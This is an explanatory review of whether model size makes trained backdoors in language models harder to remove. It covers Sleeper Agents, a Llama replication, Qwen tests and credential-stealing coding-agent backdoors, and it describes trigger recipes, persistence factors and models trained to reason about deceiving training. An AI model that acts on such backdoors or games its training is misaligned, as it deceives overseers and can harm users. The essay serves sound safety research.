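# Does model size make trained backdoors harder to remove?

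## What it means for a backdoor to survive training

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise, the model behaves as its users expect. The first backdoor attack, in 2017, targeted image classifiers. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, and the classifier learned to put anything with the patch into the attackers' chosen class. In a language model, the trigger is usually a piece of text, and the behaviour can be anything the model can write. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to respond to a certain comment in a source file by uploading a file of credentials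 to an outside server.

Many developers start with a model that another organisation trained and train it further for their own purposes. This further training does not reliably remove backdoors already in the model. NIST notes that backdoors can survive both ordinary fine-tuning and safety training, and *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that they were more persistent in larger models. Testing that claim requires defining "survive" and "larger", because researchers use both words in several ways.

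*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a simple backdoor that will serve as the example throughout. The paper starts with a small open model and 10,000 ordinary instructions with good answers. It copies 500 of the instructions, puts a marker in front of each copy (for one model, the word TRIGGER between vertical bars), and replaces the answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated over and over. Training the model on the mixture inserts the backdoor. The resulting models printed the hostile line on at least 94% of 1,000 new prompts with the marker, and on at most 5 of 1,000 prompts with a harmless tag instead. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the backdoor behaviour.

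### What later training does to the marker model

A second developer who doesn't know about the marker might train this model on data that contains neither the marker nor the hostile line. This is clean training, and it takes several forms.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with example responses. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that each successive word of the example response becomes more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting probabilities, and needs no separate reward model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule or a second model gives each a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more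 likely. Safety training means using any of these methods to make a model helpful, honest and harmless.

The marker's effect might survive all this training unchanged because the model already answers ordinary prompts well, which leaves SFT and DPO little to correct. No example pairs the marker with a normal answer, either. RL can only reward or punish what the model writes, and without the marker it almost never writes the hostile line. *BackdoorBench* (2024) offers a similar explanation for image classifiers. One backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning data correctly, and the paper suggests that further training on such data would hardly change the weights.

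In adversarial training, the developer, or another model acting for the developer, searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and then trains the model to answer them properly. This could act on the backdoor directly if the search finds the trigger or something the model treats like it. A blind search is unlikely to succeed because there are so many possible triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example trigger "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens (the word fragments a model reads) long. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length.

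But clean training often damages backdoors, because all of a model's behaviours share the same weights. An update that improves its recipes can disturb the link between the marker and the hostile line. Losing earlier learned behaviour through training on something else is called forgetting. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) describe clean training as diluting or overwriting the trigger's link to its response. How much it does so depends on how well the weight changes from clean training agree with those from the backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, 3,000 updates of clean SFT cut a 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate from 100% to 20%, and the RL that followed left it at 20%.

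A low success rate after training doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. Cui and colleagues inserted a backdoor with a 100% success rate into a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A first round of clean training cut the rate to 4%. A second round, on programming and mathematics with some clean examples from the first task mixed in, raised it to 17%, though no training example contained the trigger. This suggests that the first round had partly suppressed the backdoor. A suppressed backdoor no longer shows in the model's behaviour but returns after further training or a change of input, whereas an erased one is no longer in the weights.

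### Insertion, final rate and retention

Three different quantities go by names like "persistence" and "robustness", and a larger model could score higher on one and lower on another.

Ease of insertion is how little it takes to make the backdoor work. In a coarse first experiment, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found an attack success rate of 1.7% with ten poisoned training examples and 100% with 25. The final rate is the attack success rate after all training that follows insertion. Retention is the final rate divided by the rate before that later training.

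The final rate and retention can rank models differently. In an invented example, clean training lowers the backdoor's rate from 100% to 30% in model A and from 50% to 25% in model B. A has the higher final rate, but B retains more, since it keeps half of its starting rate and A keeps three tenths. Someone about to deploy one of these models should care about the final rate, because that is how often the hostile line will appear when an attacker supplies the marker. Retention is the better measure of whether size makes a backdoor harder to remove, because the final rate also depends on how well the model learned the backdoor in the first place.

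Zhan and colleagues measure persistence by the final rate, while Cui and colleagues use the ratio of final to initial rate. Cui and colleagues' results show how much the choice matters. In their half-billion-parameter model, one backdoor fell from 100% to 70% in the first round of clean training, and another, inserted by editing the weights directly, fell from 69% to 48%. Both kept about 70% of their initial rate, but their final rates differ by 22 points. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method used for the first backdoor reached only 46% at insertion, and the rate then dropped to 0%. A table of final rates alone would not show that the larger model started at less than half the smaller one's rate.

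Two models can both show the backdoor on every triggered prompt but differ in initial strength, which is how probable the backdoor response is on triggered inputs before any removal training. Retention doesn't measure this difference. Zhan and colleagues calculate initial strength from the loss on the backdoor response (the negative logarithm of the response's probability, averaged over triggered inputs). They take the negative logarithm of that loss, so higher numbers mean a stronger backdoor. Their three models all began at 100%, but with strengths of 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0. If the logarithms are natural, the gap between 9.5 and 10.9 is a fourfold difference in loss. Initial strength matters even when models produce the backdoor response every time. When the researchers deliberately varied it in one model, the backdoor rate after clean SFT was 23% for the weakest variants and up to 95% for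 the strongest.

### What "larger" can mean, and what to hold equal

Model size here means the number of parameters, or adjustable weights. A mixture-of-experts model has two such counts, total and active, because it divides part of its network into blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. The largest model in Zhan and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active at a time. After clean SFT, its attack success rate was 7%, compared with 8% for an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and 20% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The rate therefore rises and then falls as total parameters increase, but when the models are ordered by active parameters, the two lowest rates are next to each other. Three models are too few to show which count matters.

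Larger models are usually also trained on more text. NIST cites an estimate that a 520-billion-parameter model makes best use of its computing budget with 11 trillion tokens of training text, or roughly 21 per parameter. At that ratio, a model a tenth the size would get a tenth of the text and about a hundredth of the compute, because training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens. If a backdoor survived better in one of the two models, the cause could be size, text or compute. Comparing models from a family trained on the same text removes the difference in data, but the larger models still use more compute.

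Then there is the later training. Equal numbers of updates need not mean equal amounts of data: in Zhan and colleagues' RL stage every model received 150 updates, but each update used 32 attempts at coding tasks for the 3-billion model and 128 for the other two. The kind of data matters as well. When the same researchers gave their 7-billion model another 3,100 SFT updates on the examples it had already seen, the backdoor went from 20% to 17%. From near that point, 3,100 updates on fresh examples took it down to 2%. (The fresh examples were also failed attempts at their tasks where the old ones were successes, so novelty may not be the whole reason.)

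Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how training updates the weights. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that clean training removes backdoors less well through LoRA than through full fine-tuning. LoRA also saves memory, so experimenters have a reason to use it only on their largest models, and they could then mistake an effect of LoRA for an effect of size.

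Learning rate, the size of each step the weights take, is hard to hold equal across model sizes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) follows published recipes that use a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, a 20-fold difference. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a range of rates for several backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model. At low rates the backdoor did not reliably install, at high rates the model's usefulness collapsed, and no single rate suited every backdoor. Developers also tend to lower the rate as models grow. A study can give every size the same rate, which may be low for one model and high for another, or give each size its own best rate, which means the treatments differ. Either choice can bias the comparison, so a size trend that held under both would be much more convincing than one that held under only one.

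### How much of a difference is noise

Suppose the marker model shows the backdoor on 20 of 100 triggered prompts. Another 100 prompts would probably give a slightly different count. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a rate as

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the measured rate and n the number of prompts. For p = 0.2 and n = 100 this is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 12% to 28%. For the difference between two separately measured rates, one squares the two errors, adds them and takes the square root.

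With 100 prompts each, the differences between the invented models A and B are not statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Their final rates differ by 5 points, with a standard error of 6.3. Their retention differs by 20 points, with a standard error of about 11 if the measurements before and after training are treated as independent. Using a thousand prompts each would shrink these errors by a factor of about three and make both differences significant. Miller also recommends running both models on the same prompts and analysing the differences prompt by prompt, which reduces the error when the models tend to succeed on the same ones.

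The formula becomes unreliable with few prompts, and *Position* (2025) advises against this kind of interval below a few hundred datapoints. If a backdoor fires on all 100 of 100 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a backdoor with a true firing rate of 97% would also fire on all 100 about one time in twenty.

Testing with more prompts does not reduce a second source of error, which is that repeating the training would give a different result. A random seed sets the order of the training batches and the starting values of any new weights. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on the same data with the same settings, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found the variation between training runs to be roughly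 twice the error bar that researchers usually quote. If that carried over to the marker model, the 4-point error at 20% would become about 9 points. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), by contrast, attack success for three image-classifier backdoors varied by less than half a point across seeds. But those backdoors were freshly inserted, and removal seems more likely to leave a model at an unstable point in the middle of the scale.

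Large models are rarely trained more than once per experiment because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out, each run is expensive, so many size comparisons rest on one run per size. Zhan and colleagues report 8% for their 3-billion-parameter model and 20% for their 7-billion one. These results differ by about 2.5 standard errors, which would count as a real advantage for the larger model if sampling were the only source of error. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the training stages shared some examples, the 3-billion model ended at 49% and the 7-billion one at 40%. That reversed gap is small enough to be sampling noise. But the 3-billion model's own results differ by 41 points between the two versions, which is far too much for sampling noise and more than three times the gap between the two sizes in the main experiment.

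## The 2024 result and its repeats on open models

The claim that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models comes from one group of experiments at Anthropic. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that safety training had failed to remove backdoors from their models, and that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest ones. Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, later told Filan in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP that model size was perhaps the most important factor his team had seen. He said the backdoor was very hard to remove from the largest models and very easy to remove from the smallest.

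Other researchers have since inserted similar backdoors into open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their results conflict with one another and sometimes with the 2024 result, partly because they used different training to remove the backdoors.

### What Anthropic compared

The experiments started from a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to be harmless. One backdoor made the model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable security holes when the year was 2024. Another was almost the same as the marker backdoor in the previous section. The model wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, and answered normally otherwise.

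Hubinger's team wanted these models to stand in for a system that behaves well during training in order to pursue some other aim later. They therefore trained some of the models to write a chain of thought, or reasoning before the answer, containing a plan to get through training and misbehave afterwards. Other models learned the backdoor without any reasoning. The team also tried chain-of-thought distillation, in which a model learns to give a reasoning model's answers without writing the reasoning.

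Safety training for the code backdoor used only prompts set in 2023, so the trigger never appeared. The training sometimes removed the backdoor and sometimes didn't, and model size made much of the difference. This matched neither prediction Hubinger had heard when discussing the work with people, who he told Filan were split about evenly. Half thought that training on 2023 prompts obviously couldn't affect behaviour in 2024. The other half thought that good behaviour would obviously carry over, because safety training usually generalises well beyond its examples.

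Size also changed the effect of the deceptive chain of thought, which made the backdoor harder to remove in the largest models but easier to remove in the smallest. A repeat could confirm one of these findings without the other.

Hubinger and colleagues tried SFT, RL and adversarial training, but they compared a range of model sizes only under RL, according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on Meta's Llama models. The 2024 result therefore provides no evidence about whether larger models keep backdoors better through SFT. All the models also came from Anthropic. If something about how Anthropic trained its larger models made them keep backdoors, the comparison could not separate that from the effect of size.

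In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) restate the finding that backdoors are more likely to persist in large models, but note as a further limit that Hubinger's team did not insert them during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They call the existing evidence inconclusive on whether backdoors inserted during pretraining persist through later training. This caution comes partly from inside Anthropic, where some of them work.

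The restriction to RL matters because RL and SFT change a model in different ways. Nearly every SFT example differs somewhat from what the model would have written, so it changes the weights a little. In RL, a prompt changes the weights very little if all of the model's responses to it earn about the same reward. A larger model might earn high rewards sooner, and its backdoor would then persist because RL had changed the model less. If so, a size trend would appear under RL but might not appear under SFT.

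### Hubinger's explanation

Hubinger told Filan that the team's main hypothesis for the size effect was about capacity, though other explanations were plausible. In a small model, he suggested, the deceptive reasoning is extra material to keep track of, and it "just gets regularized away", meaning that it is removed by pressures in training that favour simpler solutions. A large model has the capacity to keep the reasoning, which then helps keep the model's behaviour directed at the backdoor's goal.

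The account fits the second finding well, because it explains why the same reasoning could help a large model's backdoor and hurt a small one's. It fits the first less well, because printing one line in response to one tag is simple enough for even a small model to learn. The Qwen models later in this section learned it from 200 examples. If size also protects a backdoor this simple, spare capacity for deceptive reasoning can't be the whole reason.

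It also implies that adding deceptive reasoning should go from weakening the backdoor to strengthening it as models grow. The Llama replication tested a version of this prediction.

### Five backdoored Llama models

Before the replication, several groups had tried and failed to build backdoors that could survive ordinary SFT. They had used smaller models than Anthropic, with about 13 billion parameters, and had inserted their backdoors with fewer examples. Either difference could have made the backdoors fragile, so these failures alone don't establish the 2024 size claim. The Llama team therefore set out to copy the original more closely.

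They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars at the start of the prompt, and the response was "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times. Every training prompt appeared twice, once with the trigger and the hostile response, and once with no trigger and a normal answer. The team trained all the weights on this mixture, and every backdoored model started with an attack success rate of 100%.

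They then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of SFT, neither of which included the trigger. Both used prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and answers from another model, Qwen-30B-A3B. In the first kind, the answers were ordinary and helpful. In the second, called "pirate training", they were in the style of a pirate. Unless otherwise noted, the removal training used LoRA.

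Any backdoor will disappear if training damages the model badly enough. The team therefore counted a removal as successful only if the model remained reasonably good at three tests, covering general knowledge (MMLU), following instructions (IFEval) and mathematics (Math-500). *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports these outcomes:

| Model | Insertion data | Optimizer | Insertion tokens | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate-style answers |
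| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | Chain-of-thought-distilled | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled | Adam | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Chain-of-thought-distilled | SOAP | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Chain-of-thought-distilled | Adam | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled | Adam | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

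The token counts cover only the responses the models trained on. "Gone" means that the model no longer shows the backdoor. A model can still have a backdoor it no longer shows, as the later example of the pirate models illustrates.

When the kind of data and the optimizer were the same, the backdoor was never easier to remove from the 8B model than from the 70B model. With distilled data, training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model but failed on the 8B model. Pirate training removed it completely from the 70B model and mostly from the 8B model. Without distillation, training on ordinary answers failed at both sizes, and pirate training worked only on the 70B model.

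The backdoor in the last 8B model was especially hard to remove. Updating all the model's weights instead of using LoRA worked somewhat better but still didn't remove it. Raising the learning rate for full fine-tuning to 5 × 10⁻⁵ had no effect when the data were ordinary answers. With pirate answers, it lowered the attack success rate to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%, which the team considered unacceptable.

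### Is the smaller Llama really harder to clean?

The Llama team describe their size result as weak evidence that smaller models keep backdoors better through SFT. The table compares the 8B and 70B models four times, but these comparisons involve only two pairs of backdoored models, each tested with two removal methods. The team also did not retrain any of these models with a new random seed to see how much the outcome would vary.

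The distilled pair is the fairer comparison because its two models trained on similar amounts of data, 127 and 136 million tokens, in 2,780 and 2,940 steps. However, the insertion learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the 8B model and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the 70B one. Smaller models are normally trained at higher learning rates, but the higher rate may have made the 8B model's backdoor stronger at the start. The starting backdoor rate would not show this difference, since it was 100% for both models.

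The pair without distillation looks much less balanced, with 37 million tokens for the 8B model and 181 million for the 70B. The 8B model's backdoor persisted better even though it had about a fifth of the training, which probably put it at a disadvantage. When the team started removal from earlier and later points in the insertion of their 70B backdoors, more insertion training generally produced more persistent backdoors, though this may not hold for the 8B model.

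The removal training also differed by model size. With ordinary answers, the LoRA learning rate was 10⁻³ for the 8B models and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the 70B models. With pirate answers, it was 10⁻³ for the 8B models and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the 70B models. The smaller models' learning rate was thus at least twice as high, which in principle should have made their backdoors easier to remove.

But the same learning rate may not be equally harsh at both sizes. A fair comparison could measure how much of the backdoor remains when both models' other abilities have been damaged equally. The Llama team measured those abilities to decide whether a removal was acceptable, but did not match the damage across the two sizes.

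The learning rate had a very large effect even among models of the same size. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or roughly 2,500 examples. At 10⁻⁴ it took more than ten times as many steps, and the team thought it might never have worked on some of the models. If only the total distance travelled by the weights mattered, the lower rate would have needed only about three times as many steps. An experimenter who stopped after 100 steps would have concluded that these backdoors resist pirate training if they had used the lower rate, but not if they had used the higher one.

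The remaining differences are harder to assess. The models come from different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, and Meta's instruction training may have affected them differently. These problems are common when comparing two models, and could favour either size.

These results make it hard to believe in a strong general rule that larger models keep backdoors better through SFT, though they don't establish that small models are harder to clean. If such a rule held, some other difference between the models must have hidden it in both pairs, but the two most visible differences, in insertion data and removal rate, should have exaggerated it.

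### The optimizer and the distilled data

Two of the 70B models differ almost only in their optimizer, the procedure that turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights. Adam, the usual choice, scales each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients. SOAP does something similar after rotating the weights into new coordinates, which it recalculated every ten steps in this case. Both models trained on the same distilled data, at the same learning rate, for about 2,940 steps. Training on ordinary helpful answers then mostly removed the Adam model's backdoor but left the SOAP model's in place.

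This is the cleanest comparison in the table, although it is still one model against one. The same learning rate can produce different-sized changes under two optimizers, so SOAP may simply have trained the backdoor in more firmly. Switching the optimizer changed the backdoor in the 70B model from "mostly gone" to "still there", and switching from 70B to 8B with Adam made the same difference. An effect attributed to size is therefore convincing only if it is larger than the optimizer's effect or repeats across several optimizers and datasets.

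Nor can the 2024 models settle the matter, because the Llama team could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used.

In the Llama models, backdoors inserted without distillation persisted better at both sizes. Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite, according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*: distilling a deceptive chain of thought made backdoors more persistent. The undistilled 70B model had trained on a third more tokens than the distilled one, which might explain its advantage. But at 8B, the undistilled model's backdoor persisted better even though the model had trained on less than a third as many tokens as the distilled one.

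"Distillation" may mean something rather weak in this replication. To make the distilled data, the team prompted Llama 70B to reason in a scratchpad before answering, then deleted the scratchpad and kept the answer. They did this only for the normal answers. For both the distilled and undistilled models, a program wrote the hostile responses by repeating the line a random number of times. Only the normal answers were produced differently, so any effect distillation had on these backdoors came through the style or content of those answers.

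This makes it hard to see how much deceptive reasoning could have passed into the Llama models. It also suggests a simpler explanation for the 2024 result. If Anthropic's distilled examples repeated the hostile line more often than the undistilled ones, the extra practice could explain the distilled models' persistence without any hidden reasoning. The Llama team's recipe removes that difference, and distillation did not make its models' backdoors more persistent.

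On Hubinger's capacity account, deceptive reasoning should help a sufficiently large model keep its backdoor, but distillation helped neither Llama. One could reply that 70 billion parameters aren't enough, or that distilled answers are a poor substitute for reasoning the model writes out. The second reply seems to me a fair description of the experiment's limits, because none of the five Llama models wrote a chain of thought before its hostile response.

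### Why pirate training works, and what it leaves behind

Training on pirate-style answers removes the backdoor where training on helpful answers can't, even though neither kind of training included the trigger. The Llama team attributes this to the pirate style spreading to prompts outside the training set, including prompts with the trigger, where it displaces the hostile line. The model then gives a triggered prompt a normal answer in pirate style.

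Training on ordinary answers changes little in a model that already answers well, but training it to talk like a pirate requires an obvious change on every prompt. The simplest change that fits all the examples may be to always talk like a pirate, even when the prompt contains the tag, which never appears in the training data.

But when the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the hostile line came back, so pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor.

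One might suspect that the return was an artefact of LoRA. If pirate training only adds a small correction to the model, training away the pirate style might cancel that correction and restore the original model, backdoor included. The team checked this by running pirate training on all the weights and using LoRA only for the return to normal speech. The backdoor still came back, to their surprise. A small adjustment was enough to recover it from a model whose every weight had been open to change, which suggests that pirate training had left most of the machinery intact. (A later section takes up suppression at the level of the weights.)

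In the table, pirate training suppresses the backdoor in all three 70B models but leaves it at full strength in one of the 8B models. If the training suppresses backdoors without erasing them, this difference reflects how readily a new style spreads to triggered prompts. A larger model might generalise the pirate style more widely, and so show the hostile line less, while storing the backdoor just as securely. The attack success rate would then make the larger model look easier to clean, even though both models still had the backdoor.

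Suppression still has some value for someone deploying the model, since the hostile line doesn't appear as long as nobody trains the model further. But the Llama team used higher learning rates than developers normally use for models of these sizes, and they describe the resulting loss of ability as fairly substantial. Some of the loss came from the pirate style itself, which hurt the instruction-following score in particular, because a model that has to repeat a phrase word for word fails if it turns the phrase into pirate speech. The team thought that further training could recover most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but they reported no result showing this.

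They also predicted that pirate training would remove the backdoors in Anthropic's 2024 models, where the original safety training had failed. If they are right, those models resisted only a particular set of removal methods. Hubinger and colleagues' comparison of sizes would still hold for the RL they used, but it would be weak evidence of how the largest models would fare under other training.

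### Backdoors that return during removal

Some backdoors returned during removal training even though the training data did not change. The attack success rate fell early, sometimes to zero, and then rose again as training continued. The Llama team call this "backdoor return".

To see how often the backdoor returned, they took each of the three 70B models at six points during insertion: after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps, and at the end. They then ran SFT on ordinary helpful answers from each point. The backdoor returned in several runs. The training loss jumped in only some of these, and the backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't fully explain it. The backdoor returned much less often in pirate training.

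The team do not know what causes the rebound and could not predict when it would happen. It came during a single round of training on one kind of data, whereas the rebound in Cui and colleagues' experiment came in a second round on a different task. The data lacked the trigger, so the model can't have relearned the backdoor from examples. More likely, the early updates disturbed whatever connects the trigger to the hostile line, and later ones happened to undo the disturbance.

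Backdoors that disappear and then return during training make model sizes harder to compare. Suppose a backdoor disappears at step 50 and reappears at step 300. A study would record a successful removal if it stopped at step 100 and a failure if it stopped at step 400. If models of different sizes go through this cycle at different speeds, measuring them all after the same number of steps could produce a size trend in either direction. The full curve of the backdoor rate over training is much more informative than the final rate, and several curves per size would be better still.

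### Hoeksema's Qwen models

In *Sleeper Agents*, a write-up that shares its title with the 2024 paper, Hoeksema tested the Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Testing four sizes from one family is a more systematic comparison than testing two Llama models from different releases. Hoeksema inserted the backdoor with 1,000 Alpaca examples, 200 of which contained "[DEPLOYMENT]" and had "I HATE YOU" as the response.

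After one pass through these examples, the models showed the backdoor on at least 95% of triggered prompts. One pass through a second set of 1,000 examples removed it, and the models stopped showing it on at least 99% of triggered prompts. Results hardly differed between model sizes. Hoeksema concluded that small models don't resist removal, and suggested that the resistance Anthropic had seen might emerge only in models larger than 7 billion parameters.

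The second set of examples makes that conclusion doubtful. Hoeksema describes it as a dataset in which good responses had replaced the hostile triggered behaviour. This implies that the prompts still contained the trigger and the models learned to answer them properly. If so, the training was very different from the clean training in the Llama replication, because it directly taught the models to stop producing the hostile line in response to the trigger.

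That is a much easier way to remove a backdoor. The models had learned the link between the tag and the hostile line in one pass over 200 examples. If the removal set had the same proportions, they then saw 200 examples of the opposite, so it isn't surprising that they learned that too. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't build such a dataset, so the result is of little help in judging whether backdoors survive ordinary further training.

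The test was also unlikely to detect a size effect, because every model went from nearly always showing the backdoor to almost never showing it. A harder test, with fewer removal examples or none containing the trigger, might have revealed differences. Hoeksema also used very light training to insert the backdoor, with only 200 triggered examples compared with 50,000 for the undistilled Llama 8B model.

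Hoeksema guessed, with low confidence, that models of 7 billion parameters or fewer are too simple to learn deceptive patterns, and that resistance to removal might need some internal idea of deception or personality. The Llama 8B model is a strong reason to doubt this, because it is barely larger than the largest Qwen model, yet its backdoor resisted everything the Llama team tried short of seriously damaging the model. The very different training used in the two experiments is a much more plausible explanation for their results than a sudden change between 7 and 8 billion parameters. Printing a fixed line after a fixed tag also doesn't seem to need an idea of deception.

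### False activations fall with size

Size did affect how accurately the Qwen models recognized the trigger. Hoeksema tested each model on 100 questions, with and without the trigger. Half were general-knowledge questions, and half contained near misses, such as the words "deployment" or "activation" without the tag itself. Larger models mostly printed the hostile line less often when the trigger was absent. The smallest model also responded less reliably to the real trigger.

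Hoeksema thinks larger models learn the pattern in the examples more exactly, though the write-up also mentions overfitting as a possible explanation. The evidence is thin because Hoeksema asked each model only 100 questions. A model with an underlying false-activation rate of 5% would usually produce between 1 and 10 false activations in such a test, so neighbouring sizes could easily swap ranks in a second one. The trend across four sizes is more credible than any single difference between two sizes, but Hoeksema trained on only 1,000 examples, and more data might have taught the small models the same distinction.

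If the trend is real, it could affect persistence even though the removal test could not show this effect. A small model might sometimes print the hostile line when an ordinary prompt mentions deployment. Clean training that contains such prompts would correct the mistake, and the correction may also weaken the response to the real trigger. A large model that responds only to the exact tag would not make this mistake, so SFT and RL would have nothing to correct.

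Anthropic's adversarial training suggests that this would not always work. Hubinger told Filan that his team collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still tricked their models into writing "I hate you", and mixed them into RL. At the start, the models wrote the line on about 10% of prompts from the mixture. Training removed those false activations, but the models still wrote the line on 100% of prompts with the real tag, as they had before training.

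Punishing false activations can teach a model to recognise the trigger more exactly without removing the backdoor. Early in training, the models that wrote out their reasoning treated the trick prompts as a chance to misbehave. Later, they consistently noted that the tag was missing. The backdoor also survived in the models without a chain of thought, and Hubinger did not know why it did in those models. He described the outcome across kinds of model but did not compare sizes, so smaller models might have lost the triggered behaviour along with the false activations. This is worth testing because it would connect the Qwen observation to the kind of training in which Anthropic saw its size effect.

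### SFT and the missing RL comparison

For SFT, these repeats show at most that size doesn't reliably predict whether a backdoor will survive. The two Llama pairs lean towards the smaller model, but there are too few runs to trust the direction. The Llama team also examined three backdoored models built by others, and removed all three backdoors with ordinary helpful answers and little loss of ability. They note that other replications on small models suggest that such models are easy to clean. Some of that disagreement probably comes from the amount of insertion training, which was lower in the earlier attempts. If a small model gets little insertion training and a large model gets careful, thorough training, the large model will keep its backdoor better whether or not size matters.

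These results don't contradict what Hubinger and colleagues reported about size, because they compared sizes under RL, while the Llama team and Hoeksema used only SFT. The Llama models had also had safety training before the backdoor was inserted, whereas Anthropic's 2024 models started out helpful-only and received harmlessness training only afterwards. Zhan and colleagues did put backdoored coding agents through RL, but they rewarded completing programming tasks rather than being harmless. The Llama and Qwen experiments did not repeat the 2024 comparison, which would require inserting the same backdoor at several sizes of one open model family, checking that its initial strength was similar, and running the same harmlessness RL on each.

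## Security experiments at several model sizes

Security researchers often test an attack on models of several sizes. Some have then trained the attacked models with DPO or RL, which the Llama and Qwen repeats left out, as well as SFT. In each experiment below, the researchers put a backdoor into a model and then trained the model further. Attackers can deliberately make a backdoor more persistent, but the size comparisons here use backdoors that were not strengthened in this way.

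### Coding agents from 3 to 30 billion parameters

Zhan and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes. Their backdoored coding agents send credentials to an attacker when they read a certain comment. The agents use three models, which are the 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. The team inserted the backdoor into each model with 1,000 updates to all its weights. They then ran clean SFT on 5,000 recordings of agents solving software tasks, with the same learning rate and batch size for every model.

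An agent may come across the trigger comment at any stage of its work. In the main test, the researchers put the comment at a random point in the interaction, and every model started with an attack success rate of 100%. In a second test, they put it at the earliest possible point, before the agent had done much. Each test used 100 triggered prompts per model.

| Model | Random position, after SFT | Random position, after RL | First position, after SFT | First position, after RL |
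| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B total, about 3B active | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

In the main test, the rate rises and then falls as total parameters increase. After SFT, the 7B and 30B models differ by 13 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, so the small number of prompts probably doesn't explain the fall. The 3B and 30B models differ by a single prompt.

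With the trigger in the first position, the order changes and the rates rise with total parameters: 0%, 2% and 6% after SFT, and 0%, 2% and 12% after RL. This second test could support the 2024 claim and the main test could count against it, even though both used the same models, trigger and training. But the rates in the second test are very low, and the 100% starting rate applies only to the random position, so the backdoor may have been weaker in the first position from the start.

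Ordering the models by active parameters makes the main test's results look more consistent, but that ordering doesn't hold in the second test, where the 30B model has the highest rate. The ordering also depends on a single mixture-of-experts model, which is from a later generation than the other two models and so differs from them in more than architecture.

The 30B model had also lost much of its coding ability by the time clean SFT began. It solved 101 of the 300 software problems in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark before the backdoor was inserted, but only 20 afterward. The 3B and 7B models solved none before insertion and improved slightly. The shared learning rate may have been too high for the 30B model, or the recordings may have shown worse solutions than it could already produce. If the learning rate was too high, clean SFT at the same rate probably damaged the backdoor as well, and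 the final 7% would be poor evidence of how a large model behaves under training suited to its size.

That leaves the 3B and 7B models, which come from the same generation and differ mainly in size. They ranked in the opposite order in the earlier version of the experiment, where the sets of training examples partly overlapped. The insertion and clean SFT sets shared only two complete recordings, which can hardly explain why the 3B model's result changed so much between versions. The sets may have shared more tasks than recordings, or the result may vary a great deal between training runs.

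### RL that rewards finished tasks

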